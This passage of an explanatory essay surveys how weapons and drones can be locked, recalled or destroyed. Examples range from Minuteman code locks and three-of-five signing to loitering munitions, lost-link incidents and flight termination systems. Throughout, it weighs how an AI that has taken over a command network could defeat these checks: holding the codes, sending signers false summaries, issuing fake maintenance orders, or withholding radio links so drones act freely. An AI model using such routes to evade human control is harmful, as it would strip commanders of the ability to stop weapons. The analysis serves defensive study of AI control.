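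A decade later, the House Armed Services Committee asked whether the claim was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports the Pentagon's reply that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM", meaning a Minuteman missile.

An unclassified Minuteman manual from June 1973 supports part of Blair's account. It describes a panel with eight thumbwheel switches that fed a code to the controls for enabling the missile, the step that prepared it to recognize a launch command. Crews were to leave all eight switches at zero under normal conditions. This does not establish that zeros would have enabled a missile, since crews might have been expected to dial in a different code when they received a launch order.

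The denial is also narrow, and could be literally true if no crew had ever enabled a missile for war, though that would be an odd way to answer the committee. Blair's version seems more likely than not, because he had worked at the panel and the zeros fit the military's known fears. Bellovin, who thinks Blair got other things wrong, was not surprised by the code, because the Pentagon was very worried that a fault in the locks or procedures would prevent a launch.

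Bellovin disputes that the Minuteman locks were PALs. A PAL is inside the weapon, behind the barrier against tampering. The Minuteman had a "use control system", which governs the launch vehicle. Such a system can prevent a launch, but it gives no protection once someone has removed the warhead. For a drone, the equivalent choice is between a lock on the flight controls and one on the warhead.

People still argue about why the code was set to zeros. In a November 2025 exchange on a cryptography mailing list, *When your security is too secure*, one writer attributed the zeros to the overriding need for missiles that could be launched. Another replied that much of the resistance was political, because senior generals thought Kennedy too young and too liberal and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. On either explanation, the organization that set the code could make the lock worthless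 without breaking it.

### What carries over to drones

A nuclear weapon spends decades under guard and may never be unlocked for use, but an army that fights with drones might have to unlock thousands a day. If it tried to unlock 5,000 a day and one attempt in 100 failed, it would lose the use of 50 drones every day, and crews would soon look for ways to leave the locks open. Strategic Air Command apparently left the locks on its missiles open, even though it had never fired one in war.

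Distributing codes is also harder for drones than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear planners found that handing out codes too widely weakened control, but keeping them in too few places left them open to destruction in an enemy attack. They settled on fairly wide distribution, though not down to the officers in charge of individual weapons. Drone crews are at the front and may need to receive a code within minutes over a link that the enemy is jamming.

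One way around the jamming is to unlock the weapon before takeoff. The Air Force unlocked the PALs on alert B-1 bombers on the ground, but the crew still needed a second code in flight before they could release the bombs. A drone would have to receive the second code by radio or carry a permission that expires. Some people also propose expiring permissions for exported arms.

Enemy troops will capture drones regularly, so designers have to assume that enemy engineers will take apart many copies of the lock. Category D locks allowed one message to unlock a whole group of weapons, but if a group of drones held the same secret code, one captured drone might expose them all. A drone that only checks signatures avoids this risk because it doesn't store such a code.

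Drones are easier to protect than nuclear warheads in one respect. A hard landing or a faulty sensor will sometimes set off a lock that ruins the weapon at the first sign of tampering. A warhead would then have to go back to the factory, whereas an army can throw away a cheap drone. The cost of the lock is a bigger obstacle. A tamper-resistant casing and a separate arming circuit could add a lot to the price of a drone, and armies buy drones because they are cheap.

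Assigning a separate code to each of 10,000 drones would be too much work for people, so software would have to do it. American nuclear forces already use a Code Management System, which became fully operational in 2001 and consists of nine software products and five pieces of hardware. Reliance on the computers that issue the codes increases with the number of weapons.

The main reason for caution in applying the nuclear example to AI is that permissive action links (PALs) were built to stop someone who had the weapon but not the code from using it. An AI system that had taken over the command network might have the codes, or be the system that issues them.

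### Three keys out of five

A common safeguard is to require several people to agree. A Minuteman launch needs both officers in a launch center, and normally a crew in a second center as well. A signing system can have a similar rule. For example, five people might each hold a key, and a weapon would accept an order only if at least three of them had signed it.

Suppose that an attacker has a 10 percent chance of compromising each key holder, independently of the others. The attacker needs at least three, and the chance of getting them is

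10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or 0.86 percent. The first term covers exactly three compromised holders, who can be chosen from five in ten ways. The other terms cover four and five.

The same arithmetic gives the chance that a genuine order fails. If each holder is also unreachable 10 percent of the time, a three-of-five rule blocks the order when three or more are missing, which is again 0.86 percent. Other rules favor one aim over the other:

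| Signatures needed | Attacker can forge an order | Genuine order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The designer may want four or five signatures on an order to fire, but one may be enough on an order to stop, because a forged stop order wastes a mission while a blocked one leaves the weapon running.

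These figures assume that the risks to the five holders are independent. If the holders all use the same signing software, and the attacker has a 10 percent chance of compromising it, the rule fails 10 percent of the time, nearly twelve times as often as before. Even a 1 percent chance of compromised shared software, added to independent risks of 10 percent each, raises the chance of failure to about 1.85 percent, more than double the original figure.

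Even well-protected keys may give little security if the holders cannot see what they are signing. Five officers in five bunkers could each have a separate key and separate software, but if they all rely on the same AI system to summarize the order, one false summary could lead all five to sign. The officers would need to read the order on equipment that the AI system does not control, and have enough time to question it.

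### Locks that bind a whole army

PALs keep individuals from using a weapon without authority. A more ambitious idea is a lock that even the armed forces as a whole could open only under agreed conditions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this as a way for the United States to reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. It considers the "active shield", the engineer Eric Drexler's 1987 term for a weapon with built-in constraints that limit or prevent its use in attack. One version would fire only after sensing that an enemy had attacked first.

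Patell and Guest set out demanding conditions. Rivals would have to be able to verify that a weapon was an active shield, that nobody could remove the constraint, and that the United States was not building unconstrained replacements. Active shields would have to make up a large enough part of the arsenal, since a country could otherwise attack with the rest. The sensors would also have to be hard for either side to deceive. The owner might fake an enemy attack to release its own weapons, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked.

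They expect narrower limits, such as geofences, to be easier because a geofence only has to determine where the weapon is, without making the difficult judgment of whether an attack has begun. Their example is a Minuteman III missile that disables itself if it enters a particular country's airspace, even though it has the range to go further.

Patell and Guest cite permissive action links (PALs) as evidence that weapons can be credibly locked, but they acknowledge that a PAL does not restrain the military as a whole. They call active shields speculative and report no working example. A related proposal would build limits into the chips that run AI systems, but its proponents say it may need several years of development.

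The proposal concerns governments, but it also applies to defection. A lock that an entire armed force cannot open would also keep out an AI that had gained control of that force. Armies are unlikely to want such a lock, because their own commanders could not open it even with a good reason.

### A legal kill switch in hardware

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed system called Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA. A registry would tie every AI system to a legally responsible person. Contracts written partly as computer code would set out what the system may do, and a separate component would check each action against those contracts before the system took it.

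In a weapon, those contracts would include the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan. The clauses needed in the field would run on dedicated hardware inside the weapon, which would physically enforce a refusal so that the main software could not override it. Certain attacks would require approval from both a commander and a legal officer, each through a separately administered system. This addresses the weakness in the three-of-five example, provided the two systems do not share software or an AI adviser.

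AULA's "legal kill switch" lets a central server revoke the system's authority and notify everything that relies on it. In a weapon, the notice triggers a hardware stop. Blycha and colleagues recognize that the stop works only once the weapon receives the notice, so a weapon out of contact would lose its authority when it reached limits set in advance.

The hardware can enforce only what someone has written down. Blycha and colleagues concede that a clause may omit something that later matters, in which case the system does not constrain it. A chip can check whether two officers have approved an attack or whether a permission has expired, but it is much less clear that it could check whether the people in a vehicle are soldiers.

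There is little evidence yet that the military version works. For the chip, Blycha and colleagues cite a provisional patent application by the company LexChip. Such an application protects an idea and does not require a working device. They leave the details of military use to a later paper and list a formal specification, a threat model and empirical testing among their open questions. The closest existing hardware they describe is Nvidia's Sentry, a reference design for computers that run AI agents. Sentry monitors an agent from separate hardware, and Nvidia claims that if the agent tries to escape, Sentry can quarantine it within milliseconds. A server in a data center has steady power and a guarded building, whereas a lock on a drone would have to work after a rough launch, in bad weather and after capture by an enemy.

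## Loitering munitions and limited endurance

Like a mine with a timer, a drone eventually stops even if no shutdown command reaches it, because its fuel or battery runs out. This limit is crude because the drone can attack at any time before then. The protection it gives depends on how long the drone can fly and who prepares it to fly again.

### Harpy, Harop and Switchblade

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) built the Harpy to hunt radars without help. Its crew chooses a loitering area and a set of radar frequencies before launch. The Harpy flies to the area, circles while it listens for those frequencies, and dives on a transmitter that matches. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023), a survey of public sources on 24 such weapons, lists its range as 200 kilometers and its endurance as nine hours. IAI calls it "fully autonomous and independent"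 in a sales brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), and advertises on its website that a crew can launch it without knowing where the target is.

The Harpy automatically aborts its attack and goes back to circling if the target radar switches off during the dive. It needs no data link to do this, because the trigger is the loss of the radar signal. An enemy radar crew can therefore interrupt the attack by turning off its equipment. IAI does not advertise a way for the Harpy's owners to interrupt an attack, although the company did develop a data link for assigning targets remotely, and some versions may carry it.

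A later version, the Harpy NG, may still attack when it runs low on fuel. If it has not found its assigned target by then, it follows an instruction the crew gave it before launch, which may be to ditch in a chosen area or to attack a secondary target.

The Harop, also from IAI, has the same nine-hour endurance but adds cameras and a two-way data link. An operator steers it to the target area, picks a target from the video and can call off the attack. The abort order travels over the data link, so jamming the link would presumably block it. Some analysts say the Harop can also find and attack a radar by itself. Watts and Bode warn that public information on autonomy is vague and sometimes contradictory, and their entry for the Harop does not cover what the weapon does if it finds no target or loses its link.

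The Switchblade 300, made by the American company AeroVironment, is small enough for one soldier to carry and launches from a tube. Its latest model flies for about 20 minutes, according to Parsch's *AeroVironment Switchblade* (2024), and the larger Switchblade 600 flies for more than 40, according to AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600*. The operator watches live video, marks a target and arms the weapon, which then follows the target by itself. Until a few seconds before impact, the operator can call off the attack and send the weapon at another target.

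The order to abort also needs a working link. AeroVironment's data sheet *Switchblade 300 Block 20* (2025) lists an encrypted radio link and the wave-off feature, but not what the weapon does if the link fails during a dive. The weapon no longer needs steering by then, so jamming may well prevent the abort without preventing the attack.

Sources disagree about what happens to a Switchblade that never finds a target. Parsch writes that it cannot be recovered and can be destroyed in flight as the battery runs down, but does not specify whether the operator or the weapon triggers this. Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine* says the operator can call it off and recover it. Parsch's account seems more likely because the maker sells the Switchblade as a munition. Popular Science also mentions a rechargeable battery, but that does not show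 the weapon can be recovered, since an owner could recharge a stored one before its only flight. If destruction in flight requires an operator's command, a jammed Switchblade may fall to the ground with its explosive intact.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew toward a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometers from the front. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. According to a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, the drone had no link to an operator, and its software chose what to hit. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes the findings in detail.

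Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators who examined wreckage from this and other attacks on the city. The drones had video cameras but no antennas to reach an operator, and none was transmitting. Inside the wreckage, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that sells from $249. Its contents were unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images the drone used for navigation and the code listing the kinds of object it was trained to attack. They concluded that people had chosen the gas station and the software had then selected an object there, most likely the propane tanks.

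Outsiders have confirmed part of this. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two drones, and the reporters photographed the computer in each. Nvidia identified both computers from the photographs as Jetson Orins, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The company said it does not sell them in Russia but cannot track resales. However, Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

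The missing antenna would prove little by itself, since a missile that flies to fixed coordinates has no operator either. The list of target types in the code is stronger evidence, because a drone flying only to fixed coordinates would not need to recognize propane tanks. This evidence is detailed and fits the hardware that reporters saw, so the Ukrainian account is probably right, but the evidence comes from one side in the war and the public cannot check it.

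Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Autonomous weapons may have killed people before. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* cites a Ukrainian official who told New Scientist that autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers in a single test two years earlier. Ukraine has also been testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea, according to its former defense minister.

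People had already picked the gas station, so the software's choice was fairly narrow. The three victims, whom the drone was not targeting, died because it failed to fly around a building, so better target recognition might not have saved them.

After launch, nobody on the Russian side could have recalled the drone, even with a valid signing key and full control of the command network. Only a drained battery, a crash or a mechanism already on board could have stopped it. Some of the drones in the attack failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so they had either no self-destruct mechanism or one that did not work.

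### How jamming removes the operator's link

Both armies jam radio signals so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. The common remedy is last-mile autonomy, in which the operator picks a target while the link still works and software steers the drone through the final seconds. In September 2026, Ukraine's defense ministry ran tests in which each drone had to lock on to a moving armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry said successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a module for this from $150 and claims that it raises hit rates two to five times. Even a twofold gain would give an army a strong reason to adopt it.

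In this arrangement, a person still chooses the target but may be unable to stop the attack. Once jamming has cut the link, the operator cannot reverse a decision made a few seconds earlier.

If the software chooses the target, the drone can fly the whole mission without a link. Then the enemy has no control signal to jam, and no transmission gives away the operator's position. The antenna that would receive a stop order adds weight without helping the attack. A designer could keep a receiver just for stop orders, but heavy jamming would block those orders too.

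Watts and Bode describe a compromise that AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, has suggested for the Switchblade. The weapon would find a target itself, and the operator would confirm it in a short burst of communication instead of over a continuous link. A human would still approve the strike but would have little chance to withdraw that approval. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* explains that the company has since added onboard target recognition to its latest large Switchblade and kept the wave-off feature.

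*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare, 2019) raises a more dangerous possibility, that commanders could tell drones to fire at their own discretion if the drones lose contact. This is the opposite of the Pentagon's 2012 rule for semi-autonomous weapons, under which a lost link ended the authority to choose new targets. An enemy who jammed drones with these instructions would give them more freedom to attack, and an AI system that controlled the radio links could do the same by not transmitting.

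Armies can resist jamming without giving up operator control. Russia has made heavy use of drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, and of mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. Both can carry a stop order. But a cable can break, and it ties the drone to a ground station, while a mesh network still depends on radio.

A communications link does not guarantee that a person will keep choosing the targets. A drone with last-mile autonomy and one that picks its own targets can share the same airframe, camera and computer and differ only in software. This complicates the treaty talks due in Geneva in November 2026.

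### Endurance from minutes to months

Limited endurance works quite differently from one type of uncrewed vehicle to another. The figures below come mainly from manufacturers and design goals. Wind, cold or a heavy load can shorten a flight considerably. The figures for the MQ-9, solar aircraft and submarines are commonly used approximations.

| Vehicle | Endurance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alpagu, a small Turkish munition | 15 minutes | Watts and Bode |
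| Switchblade 300 Block 20 | About 20 minutes | Parsch |
| Switchblade 600 | More than 40 minutes | AeroVironment |
| Switchblade 600 Block 2 | More than 50 minutes | AeroVironment |
| Warmate, a Polish munition | 60 minutes | Watts and Bode |
| Chien Hsiang, a Taiwanese radar hunter | 5 hours | Watts and Bode |
| Harpy and Harop | 9 hours | Watts and Bode |
| MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted aircraft | About a day | Approximate |
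| Solar-powered aircraft | Weeks to months | Approximate |
| Large uncrewed submarines | Weeks to months | Approximate |
| Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American ship | Months | Design goal, Klare |

Waiting for the battery to run out is a realistic way to end a Switchblade attack. But a Harpy could keep searching for targets for most of a working day, and an MQ-9 could cross several countries before it had to land. A solar aircraft that stays up for 60 days flies more than 4,000 times as long as a Switchblade 300 and recharges each morning, so worn-out parts and bad weather limit its flight time more than stored energy does.

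Seawater blocks most radio signals, so a submerged submarine may receive a stop order late or not at all, and it may have enough energy to keep operating for weeks.

Most of the vehicles with the longest endurance do not attack by themselves. Solar aircraft can lift very little, so they mainly carry cameras or communications equipment. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ordered the Sea Hunter, a prototype ship designed to search for enemy submarines and report their positions to remote human operators. But Klare notes that later ships of this type might attack submarines on their own, in which case waiting for them to run out of fuel would no longer be much of a safeguard.

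### When the ground crews stop work

A fleet of reusable drones depends on people to recharge, inspect and rearm each drone between flights. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones that each fly for 40 minutes and then need 80 minutes of servicing. Each drone repeats a cycle of 120 minutes and spends a third of it in the air. If launches are evenly spaced, the number flying at any moment is

1,000 × 40 / (40 + 80) ≈ 333.

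Now suppose all the crews stop work at once. No drone on the ground becomes ready to fly, and those in the air come down one after another. About 250 are still flying after 10 minutes, 167 after 20, and 83 after 30, and all of them are down within 40. Nobody has to send the drones a message, and having a signing key doesn't let anyone keep them flying.

Slower servicing would reduce the number of aircraft in the air but would not bring the last one down any sooner, because that depends only on flight time. If the aircraft had the endurance of an MQ-9, the last one could stay up for about a day.

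A drone can also do a great deal of damage in forty minutes. At a cruising speed of 100 kilometers per hour, it could travel 67 kilometers in that time, and it doesn't have to wait until its battery is low to attack.

Maintenance crews also have to know that they should stop work. If an AI system ran the maintenance schedule, it could keep issuing ordinary work orders. If one crew in ten believed the orders and followed them, about 33 drones would stay in the air for as long as the work continued. An army relying on this safeguard would need a way to reach its mechanics outside the network the AI system uses.

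### Weapons already in their launchers

The calculation leaves out drones that are already charged, armed and loaded. Suppose another 200 are waiting in launchers that the command network can fire. At 40 minutes each, they have 8,000 minutes of flying time in total. Launching them all at once would add only 40 minutes to the danger, but whoever controlled them could stagger the launches to keep 20 drones in the air for nearly seven hours, or five for more than a day.

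Loitering munitions make this problem worse because they fly only once and need no servicing between flights. AeroVironment sells a launcher that holds six Switchblades, and Taiwan has shown a trailer with 12 Chien Hsiangs. General Dynamics has displayed a mock-up of a tracked robot carrying 50 Switchblades. If such a robot launched them one after another and each flew for 20 minutes, it could keep one in the air for almost 17 hours.

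A loitering munition uses almost no energy in its launch tube, so how long it can wait there depends on the endurance of whatever carries it. According to Watts and Bode, an experimental uncrewed boat launched a Switchblade 300 in a 2021 NATO exercise. A boat that can stay at sea for weeks would let a weapon with 20 minutes of battery wait for weeks before attacking.

The army can limit this reserve by keeping most of its munitions out of their launchers or by requiring a person to finish arming them by hand. AeroVironment says that one person can deploy a Switchblade 300 in under two minutes, so a manual step can be quick. Commanders would still not welcome that step in air defense or in a surprise attack, when they want many weapons ready to fire immediately.

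### How much of the servicing machines can do

Automated servicing would invalidate the calculation, because if machines did all the work in the same 80 minutes, the 333 drones would stay in the air after everyone had left.

Recharging is the easiest part to automate. Commercial docking stations already let small inspection drones land, recharge and take off again with nobody present. Refueling in flight is harder, but the US Navy's experimental uncrewed X-47B took fuel from a crewed tanker in 2015.

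Klare reports that in 2018 the US Army announced field tests of four prototypes of an uncrewed vehicle that would carry infantry supplies up to 60 miles over 72 hours. Such a vehicle could bring batteries or munitions to a launch site, but something at the site would still have to unload and fit them.

Rearming a drone is harder than charging it. A machine has to handle explosives, connect the fuze and recognize damaged parts, often outdoors and with several types of weapon. Repair is harder still, because each broken drone may need something different. Machines had taken over parts of this work by 2026, but it is unclear whether any military could have kept armed drones flying for long without people.

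Even partial automation would keep the drones flying much longer after the ground crews walked out. Suppose machines could recharge and rearm the 1,000 drones, but one in 20 needed a human repair after each flight. Without repairs, about 600 drones would still be usable after ten cycles, or 20 hours, enough to keep 200 in the air. After 90 hours, about 100 would be usable, with 33 flying. The walkout would then take nearly four days to cut the number in the air by nine-tenths, compared with 36 minutes if people did all the servicing. People could shorten that time by cutting the electricity to the charging stations, if they still controlled the supply and the stations had no generators of their own.

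## Lost drones and missiles with a destruct command

Armed forces give most military drones a lost-link routine so that they can recover a drone that loses its control signal, rather than let it fly until it runs out of fuel. The routine typically makes the drone circle until the signal returns or fly back to base. Such a drone is partly permission-based, since losing the signal should be enough to end its mission.

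### Four drones that went astray

Between 2009 and 2017, four American drones lost contact with their operators and did not behave as intended. One was an armed MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. At about 5:30 in the morning on 13 September 2009, its operators lost "positive control", the ability to connect to the aircraft and steer it, according to Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* reports that the drone held a course that would have taken it out of the country, so a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote area.

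Pentagon documents that WikiLeaks released a year later gave more details, which Air & Space Forces Magazine summarized in *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010). The Reaper was heading for Tajikistan, and controllers in the United States had tried repeatedly to reconnect. An F-15E fighter fired a missile that knocked out the engine. At the last minute, a controller regained the link and steered the drone into a mountainside.

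The Air Force statement did not include the Reaper's lost-link instructions. *US Fighter Shoots Down Friendly*, a post on the blog Christian Fighter Pilot that cites Aviation Week, says the drone should have entered an emergency flight profile that probably would have taken it home. That is weak evidence, but it would be odd to program an armed drone to fly into Tajikistan.

The Navy was more open about its MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that lost contact on 2 August 2010, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. The Navy had programmed it to return to base, FlightGlobal reported, but it flew northwest instead and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, and the military came close to sending fighters. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) reported that it flew about 23 miles in 20 minutes before its crew turned it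 back some 40 miles from the capital. The New York Times put the time at about 30 minutes, a figure IEEE Spectrum repeated.

The operators recovered the Fire Scout by switching to another ground control station. The helicopter's own radio was therefore probably working, and with only one station the crew might not have recovered it. The Navy blamed a software anomaly. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that the software error combined with something a user did.

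The RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American reconnaissance drone, is the hardest case to explain. On 4 December 2011, Iran claimed to have shot one down, and four days later Iranian television showed an almost intact airframe. AIN (2011) reported that NATO's force in Kabul said only that operators had lost control of an unarmed drone over western Afghanistan late the week before. According to Dawn, the Sentinel was programmed to return to its departure base if the data link failed. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) describes the drone circling until the link returned, because wind and traffic made an automatic landing too risky. Both descriptions could be right if the drone was meant to fly home and circle there.

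American officials suspected a malfunction. Before Iran showed the airframe, an analyst at the Lexington Institute, a think tank, told the Los Angeles Times (*Drone that crashed in Iran may give away U.S. secrets*) that a mechanical fault was the most likely reason the drone had neither returned nor destroyed itself. He concluded that Iran had a pile of wreckage, but the airframe Iran later showed had not been reduced to wreckage. An unnamed Iranian engineer then claimed that Iran had used false satellite-navigation signals to make the drone land where Iran wanted. Fox News reported that a senior US official called this "ludicrous". Some American engineers objected that the Sentinel steers mainly by onboard motion sensors, and The Aviationist also doubted that false signals alone could produce such a gentle landing.

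A malfunction seems somewhat more likely, partly because Iran first said it had shot the drone down and later said it had hijacked it. But it is also hard to explain how a broken drone came down nearly whole, and neither government has published evidence that settles the matter.

The Christian Science Monitor's *How valuable is downed US drone to Iran?* quoted analysts who wondered why the RQ-170 Sentinel lost in Iran had not self-destructed, though no official confirmed that it carried a charge. US officials considered destroying the drone on the ground with an airstrike or a special operations team, according to the newspaper's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran*. Such a mission was far riskier inside Iran than in places where American troops could reach the wreck. When an MQ-9A with a dead engine made a forced landing in the Middle East in August 2025,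 US forces destroyed it where it lay, Task & Purpose reported.

Soldiers at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona lost contact with an Army Shadow drone on 31 January 2017, searched for it without success and concluded that it had probably crashed and disintegrated nearby, according to Army Times. Nine days later a hiker found it in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado, missing a wing and 623 miles from its base.

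The Shadow's normal range of 77 miles, as reported in Fortune (2017), is roughly how far the ground station's line-of-sight radio reaches, SOFREP explained. Press reports called the 623-mile distance baffling because of this figure, but the aircraft can fly much further than the radio reaches. CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado* gives its endurance as eight or nine hours. To cover 623 miles in that time, it would have had to average 69 to 78 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a small propeller aircraft. The Shadow probably flew until it had little or no fuel left.

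According to Fortune, drones that lose their link typically hover until they reconnect, which for a winged aircraft means circling. It is unclear whether the Army had given this Shadow that instruction or why it flew north. In The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017), Paul Scharre, a specialist in military autonomy, pointed out that a soldier who got lost at Fort Huachuca would not wander into Colorado. He said a person would be this hard to bring back under control only if they "went crazy or defected".

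### Why the routines failed

A lost-link routine usually runs on the computer that flies the aircraft, so one fault can break both the connection and the routine that should respond to its loss. The Navy confirmed a fault in the Fire Scout's software. The causes of the other three failures are not public and may be unknown.

Other drones have vanished. A Predator that lost its link in May 2009 did not return to its base in the war zone, and no one found a crash site, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). Another Predator disappeared in September 2017. Air Force investigators concluded that its crew had lost the link and failed to restore it "for unknown reasons".

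These cases don't give a failure rate, because drones often lose their links and the ones that fly home as planned don't make the news. They do show that an army can't count on the lost-link routine to stop every aircraft. These flights were ended by a fighter's missile, a second ground station and, in the Shadow's case, probably an empty fuel tank.

### Flight termination on test ranges

Test ranges require missiles to have a flight termination system, which can destroy or disable them if they become dangerous.

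Traditionally, the vehicle carries a radio receiver used only for safety commands. The receiver has its own battery and connects to explosive charges without going through the guidance computer, so a guidance failure or a loss of main power should not block the command. Many vehicles carry a duplicate set. The range sends coded commands, commonly one to arm the system and another to fire it, so a stray signal is unlikely to set off the charges.

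A safety officer who works for the range, not the mission team, watches the vehicle's track and predicted point of impact. The team's members have spent years on the rocket and may hope for a few more seconds of flight. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a safety officer destroyed its two boosters, which were still flying. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) mentions both that case and a Trident II missile test in which the officer came within seconds of pressing the destruct button.

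Each booster stage of a Minuteman III test missile has a long explosive charge along its side. *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024) explains that the charge splits the stage open, and the missile loses power and falls into the sea. The system protects against a missile that strays while its engines are burning.

Newer systems leave out the officer and the radio command. Before launch, engineers load the permitted flight corridor and other limits into a dedicated safety computer on the rocket. The computer compares them with the rocket's measured position and speed, and it triggers the charges if the rocket breaks a limit. Such a system has no command link to jam. But someone has to write the limits correctly in advance, and the computer needs an accurate position for the rocket.

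A destruct charge can also be set off by accident. A Fire Scout operator once triggered the helicopter's self-destruct mechanism by pressing the spacebar with a headset wire, according to a Pentagon test report quoted on the blog Christian Fighter Pilot. The blog adds that no self-destruct mechanism works with a single button, so other steps had presumably gone wrong first.

### Starship's slow breakup

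On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship left its expected path during its first full test flight from Boca Chica, Texas, and its automatic safety system issued a destruct command. The rocket broke up only after what the FAA (2023), the American aviation regulator, called an "unexpected delay". The FAA's letter does not specify how long the delay was. According to Fortune (2023), Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said the system took nearly a minute to blow up the rocket and that he had expected it to be much faster.

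A rocket traveling at 500 meters per second covers 30 kilometers in a minute, far enough to leave a safety zone. The computer had detected the problem and issued the correct command, so the failure occurred between the command and the rocket's destruction. A check that confirmed only that the command had been sent would have missed this failure.

SpaceX's investigation listed 63 corrective actions for the rocket, the launch pad and the company's procedures, including further analysis and testing of the safety system. The company said it had since made the system more reliable, according to SpaceNews. Engineers can test the charges, the wiring and the computer separately on the ground, but they rarely see the whole system destroy a full-size rocket in flight unless a launch goes wrong. Similarly, the M85 bomblet's self-destruct fuse rarely had a chance to act in the Norwegian tests.

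### Why armed missiles carry no destruct charge

A nuclear-armed Minuteman missile carries no destruct charges. Its code locks work only before launch, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) pointed out that the missile, unlike a bomber, cannot turn back afterward.

The military has resisted a destruct command since the early years of the missile force. General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command (SAC) argued that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would give informed enemy agents a way to "dud" the weapon, according to Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, cited in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024). Schlosser wrote that SAC feared the Soviet Union might find a way to detonate all of SAC's missiles in midflight.

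The risk of forged destruct orders is a more serious objection for nuclear missiles than for drones, because forged orders could prevent a country from retaliating with nuclear weapons. An enemy that believed it had the destruct codes might also be more willing to strike first.

### Frankel's destructive action link

Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, set out the fullest public case for a destruct command in 1990. He noted that governments had spent heavily on ensuring that an ordered launch would succeed and almost nothing on undoing an unauthorized one. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had each promised that after an accident they would try to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". Neither the agreement nor later meetings had led to an American system that could do this to a missile in flight. Frankel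 searched the archives of the Air Force and its contractors and asked former senior officials, including two defense secretaries, but found no official study of the idea.

He called his proposed system a destructive action link, by analogy with the permissive action link. Sensors near the silo and early-warning satellites would detect a launch. The president, or whoever held the authority to launch, would decide whether it was authorized. If it was not, a ground station would send a destruct code through satellites to the missile, and officials would give the threatened country the missile's exact position and path.

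Frankel rejected the cheapest option, a signal that only disarmed the warhead, because the other side would still see the missile on its radar and might retaliate before it landed. Destroying the missile while its engines were burning would solve that problem, and test missiles already carried the equipment, but officials might need longer than the few minutes of powered flight to decide. He therefore preferred to destroy the warhead in space, near the top of its path. A conventional explosion there might look like a trick, so one of his options was a very small nuclear explosion, which satellites could verify by its X-rays. The public would be hard to persuade, and Frankel acknowledged that the choice was not simple.

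The radio equipment was the easy part. He assumed 50 different destruct codes of 32 binary digits each, with every code sent six times. If the transmitter was active for one minute in a ten-minute window, it would have to send

50 × 32 × 6 / 60 = 160 digits per second.

A satellite in high orbit could do this with about 12 watts, roughly what an LED light bulb uses. Frankel expected the main costs to be the satellites and the changes to the warheads.

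### Could an enemy get the codes?

Frankel took the fear of stolen codes seriously and answered it in several steps. The destruct code would be a random number that matched one stored in the missile. An enemy who intercepted an old code would learn nothing about the next. Guessing would not work either, because the receiver, like the later code locks, would accept only a few attempts. With 32 binary digits and as many as 100 tries, the chance of a correct guess is

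100 / 2³² ≈ 1 in 43 million.

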